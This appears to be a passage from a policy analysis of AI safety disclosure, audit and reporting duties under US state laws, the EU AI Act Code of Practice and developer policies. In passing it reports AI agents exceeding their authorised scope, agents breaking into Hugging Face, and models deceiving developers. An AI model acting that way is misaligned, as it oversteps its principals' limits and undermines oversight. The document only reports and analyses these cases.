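Under this definition, the company whose model finds flaws in hospital software might have nothing to report. In its threat model, two programmers direct the gang's attack, so there is human supervision, and each break-in costs $2 million, one five-hundredth of the threshold. The company could warn the public about criminals attacking hospitals, deploy the model, and leave that danger out of its compulsory report. Anthropic did report cyber tests for Mythos Preview, but a less forthcoming developer could argue that it didn't have to report such tests. The EU's Code is broader here, because every signatory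 must assess the risk of a model helping people carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

The definition includes a rough test of marginal risk. It excludes information that people could get in a substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers. This prevents the problem with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, in which each version became the baseline for the next.

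### Compulsory auditors

An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois enacted a similar one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate large developers in this way and the first to require annual audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets this as a shift from trusting companies' own paperwork to verifying it.

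Under the Illinois act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

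The auditor writes a report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The report must also disclose the audit's methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and the copy the state gets is also redacted.

These audits will be useful mainly for catching companies that break their promises, because auditors check whether a company followed its framework and published the required documents, not whether its risk estimate is right. A company that assessed the hospital model badly, but exactly as its framework described, could pass. The audits are also annual, so the public might not see one covering a particular model until a year after its deployment, long after hospitals had to decide what to do about the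 warning.

California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors but does not address what developers publish. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, but NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

### What the EU receives

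The EU relies less on publication than the American states do, and more on what companies send to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk. The signatory must define the levels of risk it will accept, justify them, and outline the safeguards it would need at each level. It must also explain whether and how outsiders such as governments influence its decision to go ahead with a model.

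For each risk with defined levels, the framework also includes the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its existing models has reached, along with its assumptions and uncertainties. None of the American statutes has an equivalent. This forecast is the closest any of the rules comes to a compulsory early warning, because the company has to make it before the model exists.

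The Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a model during training. The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must send the unredacted framework to the AI Office so that it arrives within five business days of confirmation.

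A signatory runs lighter tests throughout a model's development, at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing. Before marketing the model, it does a full assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis must include threat scenarios, tests of the model and an estimate of the risk, and it also draws on information from outside the company, such as records of past incidents and the capabilities of competing models. This process covers much more of what a checkable risk analysis needs than the American summaries do.

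The public gets less, because the Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act itself requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content, but that is of little help in judging misuse.

Companies don't have to sign the Code, and those that do can still breach the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

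### Company policies as publication duties

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports on its models. If Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview met this condition, so it included the discussion in the system card and published a separate update on the risk of the model acting against people's wishes.

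The condition applies only if the model is released outside the company. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. If Anthropic had kept the model internal, outsiders might have had to wait for the next regular Risk Report.

Outsiders have reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reporting, as METR did with the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

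OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels called High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI also tied publication to release, promising to publish its test results and the reasoning behind its decision when it made a major deployment. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

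A company can change a policy like this whenever it wants. When Anthropic adopted the third version of its policy, it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). SB 53 makes such changes more visible. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification. It can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

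That penalty covers only the framework the statute requires. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Mythos system card reports tests relating to both. If the Frontier Compliance Framework is the one that satisfies SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without risking this penalty. It could still be liable for a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

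### From training to release

Under the laws in the table, a developer's duties depend on what it does with the model. None of them requires a developer to publish anything just because it has announced that a model is dangerous.

| What the company does | Duty under the EU rules | Duty in the three states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains the model | Notify the Commission; run lighter tests | Have a public framework, if the company is large |
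| Uses it internally | Continue the lighter tests | Send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, usually every three months |
| Lets outsiders evaluate it | No report to the public | No report to the public |
| Lets selected partners use it | Full assessment and report, if this puts the model on the EU market | Public transparency report |
| Releases it to everyone | Full assessment and report | Public transparency report |

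The American statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, regardless of the number of users. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, and Illinois adds research to the exceptions.

Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. On a plain reading of SB 53, giving them access counted as deploying the model, even though Anthropic never offered it to the public. Assuming the model's training exceeded the computing threshold, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report by the time the partners got access. The system card could serve as that report. Anthropic's technical post, its hashes of unpublished findings and much of the detail in the card went beyond what the statute requires.

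This definition oddly requires more disclosure from a company that does more to help defenders. The hospital company must publish a report if it shares its model with the makers of record software so that they can repair their programs, but not if it keeps the model entirely to itself. The burden is small, since a short report is enough, but a company that wanted to avoid it could describe its partners as evaluators.

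State authorities receive limited information about models that a company only uses internally, and the public receives none. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. New York and Illinois also allow other schedules, but their officials have to agree. All three states exempt these summaries from public records requests.

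### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. The public learned this from *The Wall Street Journal*, not from a document that the law required OpenAI to publish.

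If OpenAI did not release the model for use outside the company, it did not deploy it, so SB 53 did not require a transparency report. The same would be true under the New York and Illinois statutes if they were already in force. Independent evaluators could have tested the model without triggering the requirement, though their contracts might have stopped them from publishing the results.

OpenAI would have had to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders cannot request that summary and are unlikely to find out whether one exists. The Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report from January 2027, but the statute limits it to anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents.

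The internal test results probably don't count as such an incident. When a model exceeds its authority, the event counts only if the model causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt. Even the break-in at Hugging Face, which caused no reported physical harm, would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way.

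In the EU, a signatory would have tested the model during development, and might have had to revise its framework if the results cast doubt on it. But the full assessment is due before a company puts a model on the market, so a company that shelves the model has no deadline for the assessment.

One of the two rules that apply even to an unreleased model prohibits developers in all three states from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The rule covers exaggeration as well as reassurance, so a company that invented a danger to attract investors could break the law. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and covers only dangers within the narrow definition. A company can still issue a true warning without any evidence.

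California and Illinois also protect certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to officials or to suitable people within the company, whether or not the company has deployed the model. The protection applies only to staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not extend to reports made to outside evaluators. It would not clearly have covered Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who believe OpenAI dismissed them over their communications with evaluators.

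### Paperwork and secrets

Some people object that compulsory publication rewards companies for documents that sound safe. The American penalties strengthen this objection, because a company is liable for breaking a framework that it writes itself. Suppose the hospital company promises to withhold its model if tests show that it raises a gang's success rate above 2%. Anyone who sees the results can tell whether it kept the promise. A careful lawyer would advise the company to promise only "appropriate safeguards" instead, because the Attorney General would then be much less likely to penalize it.

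Even vague documents help critics, who could list what was missing from the 2025 model reports and the Mythos card only because the companies had published them. Compulsory reports also appear at predictable points, so a company can't publish only when its results are good. This is useful, though less so than publishing good evidence.

The opposite objection, that the rules expose secrets, is weak for the American statutes because companies can remove anything necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the removed text for five years. Summaries of a few paragraphs would also rarely help an attacker. The concern is more serious in the EU, where the AI Office holds full documents from several companies. These would be valuable to a thief, although the Act requires the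 office to keep them confidential.

Supporters of these rules can answer both objections by proposing a compromise in which the company files the full analysis confidentially and publishes a summary. An official can then catch a misleading summary, and attackers see nothing useful. This works only if the confidential document is fuller than the public one and someone competent reads it. The EU meets the first condition, but the states mostly do not, because companies send them only a summary about internal use. California officials could not check that summary against the test records unless they obtained the records another way, such as through a lawsuit.

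The public also needs to hear what the officials concluded. Officials in New York and Illinois can include any information they consider relevant to the safety of these models in their yearly reports, so they could say whether the confidential summaries worried them. California's statute doesn't provide for this. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029.

### What outsiders can check in a summary

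Suppose the hospital company publishes this summary: "We used our framework to assess the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It did not reach our threshold. One outside evaluator took part."

Readers can look up the threshold in the framework and see whether the company has raised it since its last model. They can ask which evaluator took part, what access it had and whether it agrees with the summary, though the evaluator's contract may prevent it from answering. If the company later tells investors that the same model can break into any network, journalists can compare that claim with the summary. An Attorney General who suspects that the summary was misleading can challenge a specific sentence.

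Readers still cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible, how hard the testers tried, or how much the model adds to what a gang can already do. They would need the figures, which the company can leave out without redacting anything. The American rules on redaction apply to text that a company removes from a document it publishes. A company that publishes a three-sentence summary of a 200-page assessment has removed nothing from the published document, so it does not have to mark or explain the omission. In Illinois, the auditor could ask to see all 200 pages, but it would be checking whether the company had followed the rules.
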